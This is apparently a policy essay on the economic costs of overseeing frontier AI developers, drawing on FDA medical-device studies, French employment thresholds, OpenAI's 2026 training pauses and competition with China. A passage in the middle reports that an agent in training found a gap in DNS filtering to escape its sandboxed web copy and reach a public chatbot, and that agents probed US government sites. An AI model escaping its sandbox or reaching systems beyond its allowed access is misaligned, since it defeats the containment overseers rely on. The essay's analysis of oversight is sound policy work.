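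Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that a lab should have enough time to meet a safety standard instead of a fixed delay, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. This is sensible and could shorten the wait for developers that are ready, but it only works if there is a standard and developers know what it is before they start.

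### What happened with medical devices

Some of the best evidence on how approval affects innovation comes from medical devices. Companies can't sell the riskiest kinds in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves them.

Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first medical device in a new product category spent 7.2 months (34 per cent) longer in the approval process than those that followed, which implies roughly 28 months rather than 21. Stern estimates that a delay of this length adds at least 7 per cent to the cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Fierce Biotech's *Study* puts the cost of the delay at $6.7 million, on top of an average cost of $94 million.

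Clear instructions from the regulator shortened the delay, while the newness of the technology explained little of it. In an earlier summary of *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2014) used approvals from 1977 to 2007 and found that later applicants waited about 40 per cent less once the regulator had issued formal guidance on what to submit and how officials would judge it.

These delays came from waiting for permission, so they don't apply to an evaluator who can't withhold it. They also don't measure the full burden of approval, since every device in the comparison needed it. The finding about guidance is more useful for AI, because a supervisor who can ask for anything and explains the rules late might cause the same kind of uncertainty without any formal approval step. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI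 both faced a voluntary federal review whose details the government had not made public. Publishing those details would take very little time or money.

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for some established devices but not others. For 12 device types, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, the FDA replaced full approval with a lighter review of whether a new product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. According to an industry survey, full approval cost $75 million on average and the lighter review cost $24 million.

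Rogers compared these 12 types with similar devices whose rules stayed the same. Patents and submissions to the FDA rose by 140 to 337 per cent, depending on the comparison group. The number of companies submitting their first device rose by 600 per cent, but from only about one every ten years for each type. Innovation increased most among smaller and less experienced companies. Deaths, hospitalisations and life-threatening events rose too, but by no more than chance could explain.

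The FDA went further with another 56 types of device, such as ventilator tubing, and generally stopped reviewing them before sale. Patenting rose by about 62 per cent, although the increase was not statistically significant in the comparison Rogers prefers. The price of outpatient procedures that used these devices fell by 32 per cent, and serious harm to patients also fell.

The drop in harm is surprising. Rogers thinks companies became more careful because, once the FDA stopped reviewing their devices, they could no longer cite its review as a defence when injured patients sued. Safety improved mostly at larger companies, which fits this explanation, because a small company facing an enormous claim can go bankrupt and never pay it.

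These large effects are a good reason to be wary of requiring approval for products that regulators already understand, but they are weaker evidence about frontier AI. The FDA chose devices with relatively good safety records, often after many years of use, whereas a frontier model is new by definition. Rogers describes review before sale as a compelling approach for high-risk, groundbreaking products. The study also can't show the effect of removing government inspectors who had no approval power.

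Approval can have benefits that patent counts don't measure. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2015) compared American and European rules for medical devices. Testing delays products and makes them more expensive to launch, but it also helps buyers tell which ones work. They estimated that the stricter American rules came close to the best balance, and that Europe could have gained from more testing. Businesses that hesitate to use AI agents might similarly value an independent check.

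Oversight can reduce innovation even without an approval step. Cunningham and Kao (2024) studied the 2019 release of a large set of reports of harm from medical devices, comparing companies' product lines that had many such reports with lines that had none. After the release, a company's chance of winning approval for a new device in an affected line fell by 41 per cent, even though the release itself didn't block any devices.

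Of these studies, this one most resembles a system in which embedded evaluators publish their findings but can't stop a project. It suggests that publicity could make developers cancel or postpone some work. That might be a loss, or it might be what the public would want if the work was dangerous, and we can't tell which from a count of new approvals.

### Rules that start at a certain size

Companies may also avoid growing if growth brings new duties. In France, a company with 50 or more employees must, among other things, set up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of payroll. None of these duties requires the company to seek permission for a new product.

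Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. An earlier version of their study covered more than 150,000 companies between 1994 and 2007, according to ITIF (2021). Since companies of different sizes may differ in other ways, the researchers also looked at how companies responded when demand grew in their export markets. Companies usually innovated more, but the increase was much smaller among those just below the threshold. These companies seem to have passed up the chance to grow in order to avoid the rules that apply from 50 employees.

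Aghion and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate the effect on the whole country. The rules acted like a tax of about 2.6 per cent on profits and reduced innovation by 5.7 per cent, enough to lower yearly growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent. This estimate is less certain than the drop near the threshold because it depends on the model's assumptions. The rules reduced only minor improvements and had no visible effect on radical inventions, because companies that did innovate aimed for something big enough to take them well past 50 employees.

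The French results are a warning for AI laws because they show that duties can discourage innovation without blocking it. A developer with revenue of $490 million might limit its growth to stay below the Illinois law's $500 million threshold. A $1 million audit would give it little reason to do so, but a resident team costing $10 million to $20 million a year would give it more, since that would take 2 to 4 per cent of the developer's revenue if it had to pay for the team.

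The $500 million revenue threshold can't affect today's leaders much because they are so far above it. 刘 reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue exceeded $65 billion by the end of July 2026, or about $500 million every three days. The threshold matters more for companies that might one day challenge the leaders. Adding duties in steps would help, as the FRONTIER Act does by reserving the heaviest duties for very large developers.

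A company could also try to stay below a threshold on paper. The June draft partly addresses this by counting the revenue of affiliated companies and the computing power used to modify a model after its original training.

### Smaller developers

Large companies can spread the cost of compliance over more sales, and already have lawyers and safety staff. In Stern's 2014 summary, companies short of money were 25 to 52 per cent less common among the first entrants to a device market than among later ones. Fierce Biotech reports that private companies with revenue below $500 million made 14 per cent of follow-on devices but only 7 per cent of new kinds of device. Stern considers this consistent with higher costs for companies with less money, though such companies may have had other reasons to enter later.

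The usual reply, that AI oversight can leave small companies alone, is largely convincing. Most start-ups never train a model with 10²⁶ computing operations, and one that can pay for that much computing can probably pay for an audit. The cost of chips and electricity keeps far more companies out of frontier AI than any current safety law does.

Exempting small developers can still fail in two ways. Customers and insurers might demand audits even from exempt companies, and the few qualified auditors might then charge more than a start-up could pay. A small company might also build a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by training it on a larger model's outputs. A government could address both problems by offering free checks to small developers whose models show dangerous capabilities, much as taxpayers fund routine meat inspection.

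### What OpenAI's pauses cost

Too little oversight can also slow a developer's work. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then had to review the affected jobs one by one to decide which could safely restart.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and a significant number of jobs involving Astra, its most capable model at the time, were waiting to move to safer systems. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to 刘, Sam Altman expected the next models to arrive soon but said the slowdown would affect later ones.

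Much other work continued, including smaller training runs and work on products for customers. Outside experts estimated that OpenAI used $4 million to $15 million of computing power just to investigate the intrusion (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The total cost is unknown.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent in training was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and reached a public chatbot. 北京商报 reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later.

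OpenAI ended that training run and decided not to restart it. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Its safety case had assumed that the agent could not reach the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company planned to stay paused until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects to pause again as other problems emerge.

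Not all of this delay can be blamed on a lack of outside oversight. OpenAI told reporters that its August safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face intrusion, and Astra's hacking ability would have required stronger protection anyway. Nobody can show that an outside evaluator would have found either gap. But outsiders can test whether a sandbox is sealed, and doing so before a training run is cheaper than stopping several runs afterwards.

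As a rough calculation, suppose a team costs $10 million a year and a two-week pause costs the developer $100 million, about a tenth of OpenAI's revenue over two weeks in mid-2026. The team would pay for itself if it prevented one such pause every ten years. If a pause cost only $10 million, the team would have to prevent one every year, which is a lot to expect. OpenAI hasn't published what a pause costs it, which would settle the question, and the calculation leaves out any harm to other companies.

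Opponents of outside oversight can point out that OpenAI stopped voluntarily, twice, because it had its own good reasons to. That is to its credit, and its quick response in September suggests that its monitoring had improved since the Hugging Face intrusion in July. Still, a company under more financial pressure might not stop. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine, The Next Web reports, but said that market pressure would help determine how long it lasted.

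Outsiders also have trouble telling why a company has paused training. According to 刘, some Chinese internet users suspected that developers might start using safety as an excuse for training runs that had gone badly. An evaluator inside the company could confirm that a pause was real and that the company had fixed the fault before resuming.

### Competition with China

Days after Altman and Amodei called for slower development, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Condon quotes him as saying that others want to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". If an American law delays every new model while Chinese developers carry on, the lead will shrink, and the American government may lose some of its ability to influence how the world uses AI.

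The medical device market offers some support for this worry. Fierce Biotech reports that the first version of the Sapien, an American company's artificial heart valve, won approval in Europe four years before the FDA accepted it. An AI developer that faced a slow review of each American release might also launch elsewhere first. Oversight of the company itself would be harder to escape, unless the developer moved its research abroad.

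Evaluators who work while training continues would delay American models very little. A delay of a few weeks would also matter less to a country that leads "by a lot" than to one that is barely ahead. Oversight could even protect the lead, since a rival would gain far more from stealing a model's weights than from the delay caused by a short review. Evaluators who found a weakness in the protection of those weights might prevent the theft of years of the developer's work.

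International agreement would answer the objection more fully, because everyone would slow down together. OpenAI says it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants tools for coordinating the pace between countries as well as companies. In September 2026 Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. That is a start, but sharing information doesn't commit either country to inspect its developers, and the United States would need a way to check that China was inspecting its own.

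### Costs that nobody has measured

There is very little data on the burden of overseeing AI developers. Nobody has published how many hours of engineers' time a visiting team takes, how many days an outside review adds to a release, or how much a month's delay reduces the American lead in AI. METR's two engagements were too short to provide good averages.

Engineers who know that an outsider may read their messages might write down less, or avoid experiments that would look bad in a report. This could make a company less safe as well as slower. Embedded evaluators could use anonymous surveys to ask staff whether they are holding back, although the people most worried about outsiders may be the least willing to answer.

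Every additional person with deep access could leak a training method, by accident or for money. Banks and nuclear plants have lived with this risk for decades, but one idea about how to train a model may be worth more to a rival than most of what a bank examiner sees.

An evaluator who spends a year reading one company's alerts can't spend that time developing better tests or studying how to make models safer. Nobody knows which work would prevent more harm.

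Delay would be the easiest cost to measure. A developer could record when each model was ready for its next step, when it took that step, and the reason for any gap. Evaluators could publish the totals every quarter. Abandoned projects are much harder to count, because they leave few records. Aghion and colleagues could detect them in France by comparing thousands of companies just above and below 50 employees, but frontier AI has too few developers for such a comparison.
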